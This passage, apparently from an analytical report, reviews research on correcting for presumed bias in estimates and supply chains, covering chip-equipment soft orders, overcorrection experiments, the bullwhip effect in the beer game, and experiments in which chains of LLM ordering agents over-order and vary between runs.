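The same four researchers, Cohen, Ho and colleagues, had earlier studied a single pair of firms in more detail. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* covers 143 soft orders from a major chip maker to one of the largest equipment suppliers over 18 months. The chip maker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery dates of 76 of the other 100.

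They assumed that the supplier chose when to start each machine so as to minimise the expected total of three costs:

- a cancellation cost *c* for each month of work on an order that the chip maker later cancels
- a holding cost *h* for each month that a finished machine waits for its delivery date
- a delay cost *g* for each month that the machine is late.

They then used the delivery records to estimate the costs that would best explain the supplier's behaviour. With *g* set to 1, *h* came out at 3.0 and *c* at 2.1, so the supplier was acting as if finishing a month early was three times as bad as finishing a month late.

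To see how cautious this is, ignore cancellations for a moment and let F be the probability that the machine is late. Starting slightly later saves the holding cost if the machine would have been early, and adds to the delay cost if it would have been late. The supplier should therefore wait until the two effects balance:

h × (1 − F) = g × F, so F = h ÷ (g + h) = 3.0 ÷ 4.0 = 75%

A supplier with these costs would plan to deliver three out of four machines late even if it trusted every order. The risk of cancellation makes it wait even longer.

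Part of this caution could come from an exaggerated belief about the chip maker. In the model, the supplier's behaviour depends on *c* only through its product with the odds of cancellation, which is about 0.91 (2.1 × 0.43). A supplier that thought a month of cancelled work was as bad as a month of delay would act the same way if it presumed odds of 0.91, which means expecting the chip maker to cancel 48% of its orders instead of the true 30%. The delivery records can't show whether the supplier feared cancellations because it thought they were worse than delays or because it overestimated how common they were.

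That wouldn't explain the high holding cost, though. The supplier may have had little to lose from being late, because the chip maker bore the cost of idle factories and had nowhere else to buy the machine.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a discount was reasonable. Cohen and colleagues mention that in 1997 Boeing's suppliers apparently didn't trust the company's forecast of strong growth, and that Boeing then couldn't get enough parts to increase 747 production. A year later, after the Asian financial crisis, the suppliers' caution looked wise.

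### People who trust when theory says they shouldn't

An incentive to inflate a forecast doesn't prove that anyone inflates it. Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) tested this in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, using a laboratory game in which a manufacturer knows more about demand than its supplier. The manufacturer sends a forecast, and the supplier decides how much capacity to build. The forecast is cheap talk and the manufacturer always wants plenty of capacity, so standard theory predicts an uninformative forecast that the supplier ignores. In the experiments, manufacturers' forecasts were informative and suppliers relied on them, even without a chance to build a reputation. Özer and colleagues concluded that trust is a matter of degree.

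Discounts worked out from incentives alone will therefore often be too large. A supplier who assumed that the manufacturer was exaggerating as much as theory allows would often correct for a bias that was smaller or absent. These results don't contradict those from the chip industry, where suppliers were reacting to the many cancelled orders they had seen, but they suggest that people don't have to start from distrust.

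People may also be slow to correct when a bias is real. In *What Affects the Market's Ability to Adjust for Optimistic Forecast Bias?* (2008), participants in experimental markets traded assets using forecasts that were too optimistic. Prices adjusted for a small bias only after traders had gained experience, and for a large one only if the forecasts were also public. In many delegation chains neither condition holds, since estimates arrive privately and the reviewer may never learn how the job turned out.

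### How people correct for a bias they believe in

Psychologists have studied correction more directly than economists have, though usually in one person's judgement and not between colleagues. According to the *flexible correction model*, which Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, describe and test, people correct a judgement when they

1. are willing and able to look for possible biases,
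2. find something that might be biasing them,
3. have a theory about the direction and size of its effect, and
4. are willing and able to adjust for it.

People adjust for the bias they believe is there, so a mistaken belief can lead them to overshoot or to correct for a bias that doesn't exist. If they get the direction wrong, they make the existing bias worse, as when a reviewer cuts an estimate that was already too low.

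In their first experiment, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official and then a speech in which the official argued that students should have to pass general exams before graduating. In half of the interviews, the official praised Ohio State's students above those at a rival university where the official had once worked, and in the other half, the official criticised them. Half of the speeches contained strong arguments, such as higher starting salaries for graduates, and half weak ones, such as the claim that anxiety about exams motivates students.

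The researchers asked half of the students, just before they gave their opinion of the exams, not to let "non-speech factors", such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings. The researchers combined five ratings into a standardised score, with higher scores meaning more support for the exams.

| | No instruction | Asked to ignore the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable speaker | 0.18 | −0.07 |
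| Dislikeable speaker | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.53 | −0.30 |

Without the instruction, students tended to agree more with the likeable speaker, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). With the instruction, they agreed slightly more with the dislikeable one, and the interaction between speaker and instruction was significant (p < 0.01). Most of the change came from students who had read the dislikeable speaker, whose support rose by 0.58. Support for the likeable speaker fell by 0.25, which could have been due to chance.

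Students who received the instruction adjusted their opinion of the exams but didn't weigh the arguments more carefully. Strong arguments gained more support than weak ones (0.29 against −0.29), and the gap was about the same with or without the instruction. If reviewers behave similarly, telling them to watch out for padding may lead them to make larger cuts without checking the estimates more closely.

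The second experiment is closer to the case where the presumed bias doesn't exist. The speaker's likeability had no effect on students who thought carefully about the message and weren't told to correct for it. When Petty and colleagues told such students to correct for likeability, the correction created a bias in the opposite direction, and the dislikeable speaker became more persuasive than the likeable one.

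An experimenter had told these students to correct their own reactions, whereas a reviewer corrects someone else's figure, often unprompted. The experiments therefore support the mechanism but don't show how common it is at work. There was also no correct opinion about the exams, so "too much" correction here means only that the speaker's likeability had the opposite of its usual effect.

Research also finds that people overshoot when they try to disregard information they have already used. *Overcorrection* describes two job candidates, each with two positive recommendation letters. The second also had a negative letter that later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants rated the second candidate more highly, although the useful information about the two was the same. A reviewer who learns that part of an estimate is padding might similarly remove more than the padding.

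An auditor can't assume that a reviewer who has been warned about a bias will overcorrect. In a passage quoted on Econlib, a 1994 review by Wilson and Brekke describes "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" in studies that warned people about bias. In some studies the warning removed the bias, and in others people adjusted too little.

The bias may also vary too much for one rule of thumb to correct it. Bromiley (1987), in *Do Forecasts Produced By Organizations Reflect Anchoring and Adjustment?*, looked for a simple, consistent bias in organisations' forecasts and found that it varied. IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, reports that biotechnology firms' revenue forecasts for the following year were 49% too high, while retailers' forecasts were 41% too low. An investor used to biotechnology firms might cut every forecast by a third, which would be about right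 for those firms. For a retailer with actual revenue of 100 and a typical forecast of 59, the same cut would give an estimate of 39.

### Signs in an organisation's records

A reviewer who regularly lowers high estimates need not be assuming that anyone pads them. Suppose similar jobs have taken 100 hours on average, and an honest engineer estimates 140 for the next one. If estimates are typically wrong by about as much as jobs differ from one another, the best guess is halfway between, or 120 hours. The reviewer would make this 14% cut only because unusually high estimates are often partly due to chance. Rasmusen makes a related argument about innovation, that a firm should reject proposals that don't look substantially better than what it already does, and should be stricter the more successful it is.

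People also give too little weight to other people's opinions compared with their own, which can look like suspicion when there is none. Yaniv (2012) explains that they may do so because they know the reasons for their own view but not for someone else's. In earlier experiments, participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them.

A reviewer's treatment of low estimates helps to tell these cases apart. A reviewer who is allowing for chance should raise an unusually low estimate, as from 60 hours to 80 in the example above. One who trusts their own view too much will raise estimates that fall below it and lower those above it. One who presumes padding will cut even the low estimates. Cuts of the same round percentage on very different jobs also suggest that the reviewer is presuming padding, particularly if they have written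 no reason specific to the job.

A reader can also check whether the cut depends on who sent the estimate. In the chip maker's case, earlier cancellations slowed work on the current order. A reviewer who cuts two similar estimates by different amounts because they came from different people is probably reacting to a reputation, which may or may not be deserved.

The auditor can conclude that the correction is mutual only after seeing the sender respond too. The following invented record shows what to look for.

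| Job | Engineer's working estimate | Submitted | Approved | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 60 | 66 | 60 | 63 |
| 3 | 200 | 232 | 200 | 205 |
| 4 | 80 | 98 | 80 | 77 |
| 5 | 150 | 193 | 150 | 152 |

The approved hours are close to the hours taken, so an audit that compared only those two columns would find nothing wrong. But the engineer's padding has risen from 5% to 29%, and the reviewer's cut has risen from 5% to 22%. The most revealing column is the working estimate, which probably isn't in the official file but may be in a planning spreadsheet or a staffing request. Without it, the auditor can divide the submitted hours by the hours taken. That ratio also rises, from 1.07 to 1.27, but less smoothly because it includes ordinary forecasting errors.

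Padding can grow for other reasons, such as engineers becoming more cautious after an overrun, so a change of reviewer gives a better test. If a new reviewer approves estimates without cutting them and the engineers' padding shrinks over the next few jobs, they were probably padding to offset the old reviewer's cuts. If a reviewer takes 22% off a new engineer's first estimates before that engineer has finished a job, the reviewer is correcting for what other engineers did.

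## Telling correction apart from other causes of the bullwhip effect

A bullwhip effect is not in itself evidence of compounding corrections. The term describes orders that swing more widely at each step of a supply chain from the shop back towards the factory. This often happens, and firms keep dated records of their orders, so supply chains seem a good place to look for such corrections. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for its nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain, and its executives named the effect, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Orders would swing like this if each firm inflated them to offset what it expected its supplier to do, but they can swing just as widely when no firm presumes a bias in another.

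### The beer game and the bullwhip ratio

Much of the evidence comes from the beer game, a simulated supply chain in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Researchers have run it with students, managers and, recently, LLM agents. Each player decides only how much to order from the next firm up the chain, or, at the factory, how much to brew. A typical week goes like this:

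1. Each player receives the beer that their supplier shipped two weeks ago.
2. Each player receives the order that the firm below placed two weeks ago. The retailer sees customer demand immediately.
3. Players ship as much as they can and owe the rest as a backlog.
4. Players place their own orders.

A player therefore waits at least four weeks for beer, or three at the factory. Every case costs $0.50 a week while it sits in stock and $1 a week while a player owes it. The team tries to keep its total costs low, but the players aren't allowed to talk to each other.

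Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5 onwards. This increase was the only outside disturbance, yet factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average. Teams spent about ten times what a simple ordering rule would have cost.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases, and blamed the customers for their own poor results. Few suggested that the players had caused the swings. An auditor who asks the links in a real chain why their orders jumped may also get sincere but mistaken answers.

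The *bullwhip ratio* is the variance of a link's orders (their average squared distance from the mean) divided by the variance of either customer demand or the orders the link receives. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) use orders received and calculate ratios of 1.77 for the wholesaler, 1.96 for the distributor and 1.60 for the factory from Sterman's data. Multiplying these ratios shows that the factory's orders had about 5.5 times the variance of the retailer's.

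A correction factor multiplies the ratio by its square. A wholesaler who adds 25% to every order multiplies the variance by 1.25², or 1.56. But a wholesaler who received everything they ordered couldn't do this for long, because unsold beer would pile up, so over-ordering has to come in bursts unless the supplier regularly delivers less than the wholesaler orders. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out correction either. If a retailer adds 25% and the wholesaler then cuts 20%, the wholesaler's orders vary exactly as much as customer demand.

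### Four causes, only one of them a correction

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) starts with a retailer who produces no bullwhip effect. This retailer tops up the stock to the same level every week, so each order equals the previous week's sales. That is the best policy under four conditions: past sales don't help predict future ones, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. Dropping the conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect.

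Correct forecasting can cause a bullwhip effect even when the retailer presumes no bias in the supplier. If high sales this week make high sales next week more likely, a sensible retailer replaces what customers bought and also raises the stock level. Suppose that, on average, half of any departure from normal sales carries over into the next week. The formula in Lee and colleagues then gives a bullwhip ratio of 1.75 when goods arrive in the week the retailer orders them, and 2.64 when they take two weeks longer.

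Firms often batch their orders to save on transport and paperwork. Suppose ten shops each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders once every five days. If each shop picks its order day at random, the variance of the supplier's daily orders is 45 times the variance of total daily sales. If all ten order on the same day, it is 445 times as large. If two shops order each day, the variances are equal. The shops' beliefs about the supplier are the same in all three cases.

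**Price changes.** When a retailer expects a low price to end, it stocks up, then orders little or nothing for a while. This involves a prediction about the supplier, but the retailer is taking advantage of the price rather than correcting for a presumed bias in what the supplier sends.

During a shortage, a factory may divide its output among shops in proportion to their orders. A shop that expects this has a reason to order more than it needs. The cut it expects the factory to make is the presumed bias, and the inflated order corrects for it.

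Such corrections can compound. Suppose two shops each need 120 units of beer in a busy month, and the factory can make only 192. If both order 120, each receives 96, or 80% of its order. Next time, each shop orders 150 so that 80% of the order will be 120. But the factory can still make only 192, so each again receives 96, now 64% of its order. To offset that cut, each would have to order 187.5. If the shops keep reacting to the last cut, their orders grow by 25% each time, while each still receives 96 units.

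Lee and colleagues analyse a single round of ordering in which shops foresee one another's orders and nobody knows how much the factory will make. The shops still order more than they would if supply were unlimited, but they limit the excess because they might receive everything they asked for. Free returns and easy cancellation remove that restraint. Since shops inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, busy months look busier than they are. Suppose the shops in the example need 80 units in a quiet month and 120 in a busy one, but order 80 and 150. Their orders then swing by 70 units while real demand swings by 40. With equal numbers of quiet and busy months, the bullwhip ratio is 3.1.

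The problem grows when there is a wholesaler between the retailers and the factory. If customers want 120 units, retailers who fear a shortage at the wholesaler order 150. The wholesaler takes the 150 as real demand, expects the factory to deliver 80% of its order, and orders 187.5. The factory receives orders for 56% more than customers want because the retailers and the wholesaler have both corrected for the same cut.

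Lee and colleagues note that retailers also inflate their orders to protect themselves against an "imaginary shortage", and that a manufacturer can reduce this by sharing information about its production and stock. They suggest allocating scarce goods by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, which removes the reward for an inflated order even when the shortage is real.

### Amplification without suspicion

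Chen and his co-authors calculated how much variability forecasting alone can add. The retailer in their model forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last *p* weeks and aims to have enough in stock or on order to cover forecast demand over the delivery lead time of *L* weeks.

1. Each week, the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, which changes the forecast by (newest − oldest) ÷ p.
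2. The target stock is L times the forecast, so it changes by (L ÷ p) × (newest − oldest).
3. The retailer orders enough to replace the latest sales and reach the new target, which comes to (1 + L/p) × newest − (L/p) × oldest.
4. If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the bullwhip ratio is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which simplifies to 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The ratio is at least this large for a retailer who also keeps safety stock based on recent forecast errors. In the model, retailers can return excess goods free of charge, but Chen and colleagues report similar results from simulations without that assumption.

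With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five lowers it to 1.22, because a single unusual week changes the forecast less.

In a chain of three such links, where each sees only the orders from the link below, the ratio for the whole chain is at least 2.12³, or 9.5. This lower bound is cautious because each link's orders already contain the previous link's reaction to the same sales. Tracing the orders through all three links gives 13.5 when nobody keeps safety stock. If every link instead forecasts from what customers buy, the lead times add up, and the formula with L = 6 gives 6.3. Sharing customer sales data therefore reduces the effect a great deal but doesn't remove it.

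No link in this model presumes a bias in another, although the multiplication looks just like compounding corrections. If anything, the links are too trusting, because each treats its customer's orders as real demand. A wholesaler who knew that retailers overreact and discounted their orders accordingly would make the chain more stable. Some corrections for a neighbour's bias would therefore show up in the records as a smaller bullwhip effect.

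### Orders that players forget to count

The beer game rules out three of the four operational causes. Customers don't compete for scarce goods, because the factory has unlimited capacity and each supplier has only one customer. Orders have no fixed cost, and prices don't change. Competition for scarce goods is the only one of the four causes that counts as a correction, so the large swings in Sterman's results need another explanation.

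Sterman proposed that players order according to a simple rule:

order = expected incoming orders + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. A backlog counts as negative stock. Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The average estimate of β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders.

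Suppose a player is 12 cases short and tries to make up half the shortfall each week. If β is 0, the player orders 6 extra cases in each of the four weeks before the first extra beer arrives, or 24 in all. Sterman compares this player to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the food hasn't come yet. If β is 1, the player orders 6 extra cases, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 12.

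One factory player in the experiment behaved almost exactly like this, with a β of 0 and an α of 0.65. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory player took account of everything on order. That player's distributor raised its orders to 50, but the player's own orders rose only 85% as much.

Like the second and third reviewers, who cut an estimate that the first had already corrected, the diner corrects again for a problem that has been dealt with. But the reviewers can't see what the others did, while the beer game player has all the information and is repeating their own correction. Telling this player that the supplier is reliable wouldn't help.

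Lee and colleagues agree that players overlook goods on order, but think this may be only part of the explanation. Sterman's players didn't know what customers would buy, so they could reasonably treat a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. Forecasting alone could then have produced a bullwhip effect.

Croson and Donohue removed the need to forecast customer demand from the game. They told 44 business students that customers would buy anywhere from 0 to 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout. Players therefore had no reason to treat a high week as a sign of higher demand to come, and in theory each should simply have ordered what their customer ordered. But the variance of orders rose from one link to the next in 82% of cases, where chance alone would give about 50%. The average ratios between successive links were 1.73, 2.11 and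 1.48, close to those from Sterman's game. All 44 players gave less weight to a case on order than to a case in stock.

In a second study with 44 other students, everyone could also see how much stock each member of the chain had. The variance still rose in 69% of cases, and 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to goods on order. Orders did vary less overall, mainly at the distributor and the factory, perhaps because those players could anticipate problems.

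These experiments show that none of the four operational causes is necessary for a bullwhip effect, but not whether players were also reacting to what they expected of each other. In the first study, with stock and goods on order held equal, players ordered only about a third of a case more for each extra case ordered from them, which may be a sign of discounting. A distributor who knows that end customers never buy more than 8 cases might well discount an order for 20. But the average includes the retailers, who had no player below them to distrust, and a player who merely prefers steady orders would behave the same way.

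### Do players distrust one another?

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, tested distrust more directly. They suspected that players hold extra stock because they can't be sure the others will order sensibly, which the paper calls "coordination risk". To isolate this risk, they made the game as predictable as possible. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and all the players passed a quiz showing they knew this. The chain started in balance with no stock, so the best policy was for everyone to order 4 cases every week.

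The experiment had four treatments, with 40 students in each. In the second and third, the experimenters publicly announced the best rule, which was to keep stock plus goods on order at 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. In the third, each student also played with three computer programs and knew that the programs would follow the rule. The fourth matched the baseline except that every player began with 12 cases in stock.

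Because customer demand never varied, the researchers couldn't divide the variance of orders by the variance of demand, so they compared the standard deviations of orders instead. The first two columns of results leave out a few extreme teams.

| Treatment | Median standard deviation of orders | Median share of goods on order counted (β) | Players who departed from 4 cases unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
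| Baseline | 15.7 (retailers 3.9) | 0.08 | 72% |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 (retailers 2.5) | 0.10 | 75% |
| Best rule announced, partners automated | 1.7 | 0.14 | 69% |
| Extra starting stock | 3.8 | 0.24 | not given |

Even in the baseline game, where the only uncertainty was how the other players would act, orders became more variable from one link to the next in 79% of cases. Some players wrote afterwards that they knew 4 was the best order but didn't think their teammates did. One retailer kept a few cases "just in case something happened along the line". Announcing the rule cut the variability by about two-thirds, and extra stock reduced it even more. Croson and colleagues conclude that coordination risk may be one cause of the bullwhip effect.

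The details support this idea less well. The last column counts players who ordered something other than 4 before they saw any change in their orders, deliveries or stock. If players did this because they distrusted their partners, it should have become rare when programs replaced the partners. Instead it was about as common, and the average excess order was 3.9 cases, compared with 2.6 in the baseline. The researchers speculate that players may unconsciously fear that others won't use the best rule, even when they know their partners are programmed to follow it. Players may also have consciously doubted the guarantee, or just wanted something in stock.

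The comparison that best isolates trust also shows no clear effect. A player with automated partners never faces erratic orders, so the fair comparison is with retailers, who always receive orders for 4 cases. The standard deviation was 3.9 for baseline retailers and 1.7 for players with automated partners, a statistically significant difference. But the players with automated partners had also been told the best rule. Among retailers who had been told the rule and played with people, the standard deviation was 2.5, and the difference between 2.5 and 1.7 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Even a real difference might have come from steadier deliveries rather than trust, since the programs ran short only if the human player disrupted the chain.

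Players may instead have reacted less strongly to shortfalls. The median α fell from 0.47 in the baseline to between 0.24 and 0.28 in the other treatments, though these differences were at most marginally significant. In a simulation, reducing α from 0.47 to 0.28 for all four players lowered the first peak in factory orders from 16 cases to 10. The researchers compare the players to drivers, who have to be ready to brake hard if they think the car in front may brake for no reason, but can slow down gently if they trust the driver ahead or keep a longer distance. This would explain why both the announcement and the extra stock helped. But extra stock makes a shortfall less urgent whether or not a player distrusts anyone, so the fourth treatment can't separate the two explanations.

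Coordination risk also differs from presumed bias. A wholesaler who orders 2 extra cases because the distributor is unpredictable is adding a margin, like the specialists who reported their 95th percentiles. The wholesaler would be making a correction if they ordered 8 cases to get 4, assuming that the distributor would send half. The experiment mainly tested margins, and players could have wanted a margin without thinking that their partners erred in any particular direction.

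About a fifth of the players behaved in a way that more closely matches correction. They seem to have hoarded, because their orders fit a model with rising stock targets much better than one with fixed targets. In the rising-target model, players aim for more stock when incoming orders increase, and order more when the supplier seems slow. In the most extreme team, which the main analysis leaves out, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, but the wholesaler once ordered 30,000 and the distributor 20,000. The rising-target model explains over 70% of the variation in the wholesaler's and distributor's orders, while the fixed-target model explains less than 5%.

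These players behaved as if they were competing for scarce beer, although they had no competitors and the factory had no capacity limit. If they ordered more because they expected the supplier to send less than they asked for, they were correcting for a presumed shortage. But Croson and colleagues inferred the hoarding from orders and deliveries, not from players' stated beliefs, and they suggest that stress may have triggered it.

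### What a high bullwhip ratio can establish

A high ratio shows that variability grows along a chain, but not why. A retailer who multiplied every order by 1.46 would have about the same ratio as the moving-average retailer, 2.12. Growth at every link, as in Sterman's game, isn't evidence of suspicion either, because the chain of trusting forecasters also produces it.

A test of whether links are correcting has to change what they believe about their neighbours while keeping demand, delays, prices and the rules for sharing out goods the same. For instance, a supplier could show its customers that it has plenty of capacity. If they then order less for the same sales, they were probably inflating their orders to offset an expected shortage. The treatment with automated partners came close to such a test, and the unprompted extra orders continued.

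The bullwhip experiments are therefore weak evidence that people correct for presumed bias. The best evidence of this from supply chains is still that the chip maker's suppliers delayed work after seeing many cancelled orders. The bullwhip research is stronger evidence about what happens after a link overreacts, whatever the cause. Links further up mistake the inflated order for real demand and add their own reaction. In the three-link example, this roughly doubles the variance compared with a chain in which everyone can see what customers bought.

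## Predicting how chains of LLM ordering agents behave

Chains of LLM agents can pile up extra orders as human players do, but experiments so far don't show that they do it because they distrust their neighbours. Most of these experiments use some version of the beer game, where an agent that places a large order, like a person, may be preparing for a risk, overlooking goods on order, ordering in batches or correcting for a presumed bias. How much the orders swing also depends heavily on the model.

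### Four buffers for one typhoon

Links can prepare too much without distrusting one another if each prepares for the same event and ignores what the others are doing. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates a chain in which an overseas factory ships goods through a port to an importer, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. Customers buy 4 units a day on average. On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.

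The researchers first worked out how the chain would behave under fixed ordering rules, with each firm ordering enough to keep its stock plus goods on order at a target level. A three-day closure would deprive the importer of about 12 units, so a 50% chance of closure means an expected loss of 6. The standard buffer raises the target by that amount. The table shows how the warning changes the expected cost of the whole chain, compared with no warning.

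| Size of buffer | Importer only | All four firms |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the standard | saves 5.1 | costs 2.0 |
| Standard | costs 0.9 | costs 62.8 |
| Four times the standard | costs 110.9 | costs 787.6 |

A closure without an early warning raises the chain's cost by 115.5. The best buffer, which is half the standard size and held only by the importer, saves 6.3.

The same buffer does so much harm when every firm adds it because orders and deliveries are delayed. An order takes two days to reach the supplier and the goods take two more to arrive, so the importer must order by day 12 to get anything through the port in time. Suppose all four firms raise their targets by 6 units on day 11.

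1. The importer orders 6 extra units, which can arrive on day 15.
2. The wholesaler also orders 6 extra units, and the importer receives this order on day 13.
3. The retailer's extra order reaches the wholesaler on day 13. The wholesaler passes it on, and it reaches the importer on day 15.
4. The importer now owes 12 extra units and can't replace them before the port closes, because anything it orders on day 13 would arrive on day 17.

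The importer therefore enters the closure 6 units worse off than if nobody had prepared. In the simulated runs where the update was right and the port closed, the retailer's backlog fell from 65.7 to 38.0 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit owed for one day), but the importer's rose from 107.9 to 146.6. The retailer and the factory also held more stock.

At four times the standard size, even the importer alone is preparing to lose 24 units, when the closure can take at most 12. If all four firms do this, they aim to hold a total of 96 extra units, which is 24 days of customer demand.

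These buffers are margins, not corrections, because no firm presumes that another is making a mistake.

### How four models responded to the warning

Joo and colleagues then let LLM agents place the orders. The same model ran all four firms, but as separate agents that couldn't see one another's stock or orders. The researchers prompted each agent to minimize the total cost across all four firms. They tested each model on ten sequences of customer demand, using one prompt wording and low reasoning effort.

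The extra orders in the table are those from days 11 to 15 when the update says the storm is heading for the port. The costs are averages over all outcomes, including false alarms.

| Chain | Extra orders, all firms | Of these, retailer and wholesaler | Cost of the warning | Demand sequences on which cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buffer at importer | 14.0 | 0 | saves 2.0 | not given |
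| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 7.7 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 15.7 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 12.4 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 |

The rise in cost was statistically significant for Opus and Sonnet (p = 0.002 for each, the lowest value possible with ten sequences) but not for Terra (p = 0.56) or Sol (p = 0.19). Sol did, however, perform significantly worse than the best fixed rule. No LLM chain gained from the warning on average, even when the port closed.

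Opus ordered the most extra stock, yet Sonnet lost far more. Fixed-rule buffers that produced as many extra orders as Sonnet's lost only 23.0 to 36.7. Much of the difference seems to come from how the agents treated goods on order. Sonnet's agents counted at most 27% of them, less than the 34% average for Sterman's human players, while the other three models counted 47% to 90%. The Sonnet wholesaler kept ordering before and during the closure. When the port closed after a correct update, the importer's backlog was three times what it was without a warning. The importer also ordered more while the port was shut, although nothing could arrive until it reopened.

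A test in calm conditions would have missed most of this. In normal weather, orders varied less than customer demand at every firm in all four LLM chains, so there was no bullwhip effect. But Opus and Sonnet already cost 44% and 77% more than the fixed rule, mainly because they held more stock. To predict how a chain will behave in a crisis, an auditor could check whether its agents order less when more goods are already on the way.

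### When identical runs drift apart

Even if nothing changes in the market, a chain of LLM agents may behave differently each time it runs. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the beer game 30 times with the same customer demand and prompts. The agents' orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew from the retailer towards the factory and from week to week. The researchers call this growth *agent bullwhip*, and measure it for each week with the ratio

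variance of a link's order across runs ÷ variance of the order from the link below across runs

Suppose that in week 15 the standard deviation of orders across runs is 2 cases for the wholesaler and 6 for the distributor. The ratio of their variances is 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The ordinary bullwhip ratio instead uses the variance across weeks within a single run. A factory whose orders alternate between 0 and 16 cases identically in every run therefore has a large ordinary bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip.

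The differences between runs remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. A simplified model in the paper shows how small random errors could produce them. Each firm's target stock is off by a random amount with variance σ² every week. An error raises one week's order and lowers the next, so it adds 2σ² to the variance of that firm's orders. In the paper's lower bound, this variance then grows at each firm further up by the factor

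Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that a firm aims to cover, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the newest order. The firms in this model make no assumptions about their neighbours. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If σ is 1 case at every firm, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2 × (1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³) = 55.9, a standard deviation of 7.5 cases, compared with 1.4 at the retailer.

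An obvious remedy for variation between runs is to ask the model for each order many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, but the runs still differed widely. They explain that the agents lack a sound ordering policy, so voting repeats errors such as overreacting to a backlog. This is only a partial explanation, because a consistently bad policy should still produce the same bad orders each time. Perhaps two answers are sometimes almost equally common, and the chain then amplifies whichever one wins.

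### How the agents compare with human teams

LLM chains have beaten the average human team by a wide margin, though this comparison is biased in their favor. Long and colleagues compared them with student teams, whose 20-week games cost $3,207 on average after the researchers dropped one extreme result. The table gives average costs in dollars for the same game.

| Model | Unaided | With a budget cap | With customer demand shared | With both |
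|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not given |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |

(The text of the paper calls the last model Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed cost table calls it Qwen2.5 3B.)

Four expensive games raise the human average. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams spent less than the average unaided chain of GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's advantage is more convincing, because only one human team, at $695.50, beat Qwen's unaided average. These models are all older than the ones in the typhoon experiment, so the costs are a better guide to which remedies to try than to what current models would achieve.

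### Caps, shared demand and further training

A spending cap works even if no one knows why an agent over-orders. In the 20-week game, a fixed budget lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen, which rarely needed it. In a separate 25-week test, Long and colleagues limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand. Qwen's average cost fell by 22%, and the cost of its most expensive run fell by 45%. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26% of the average to 12%. A firm has to predict total demand to set such a cap in advance, and a cap that is too tight would stop agents from responding to a real increase in demand.

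Showing every agent what customers bought that week also cut costs for all four models, by 7% to 38%. When agents also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's demand alone.

The wording of the goal can also matter. The researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. They report that this cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% and had a negligible effect on more advanced models. But in their table, the new wording raises Qwen's cost by 70%, from $728 to $1,236.

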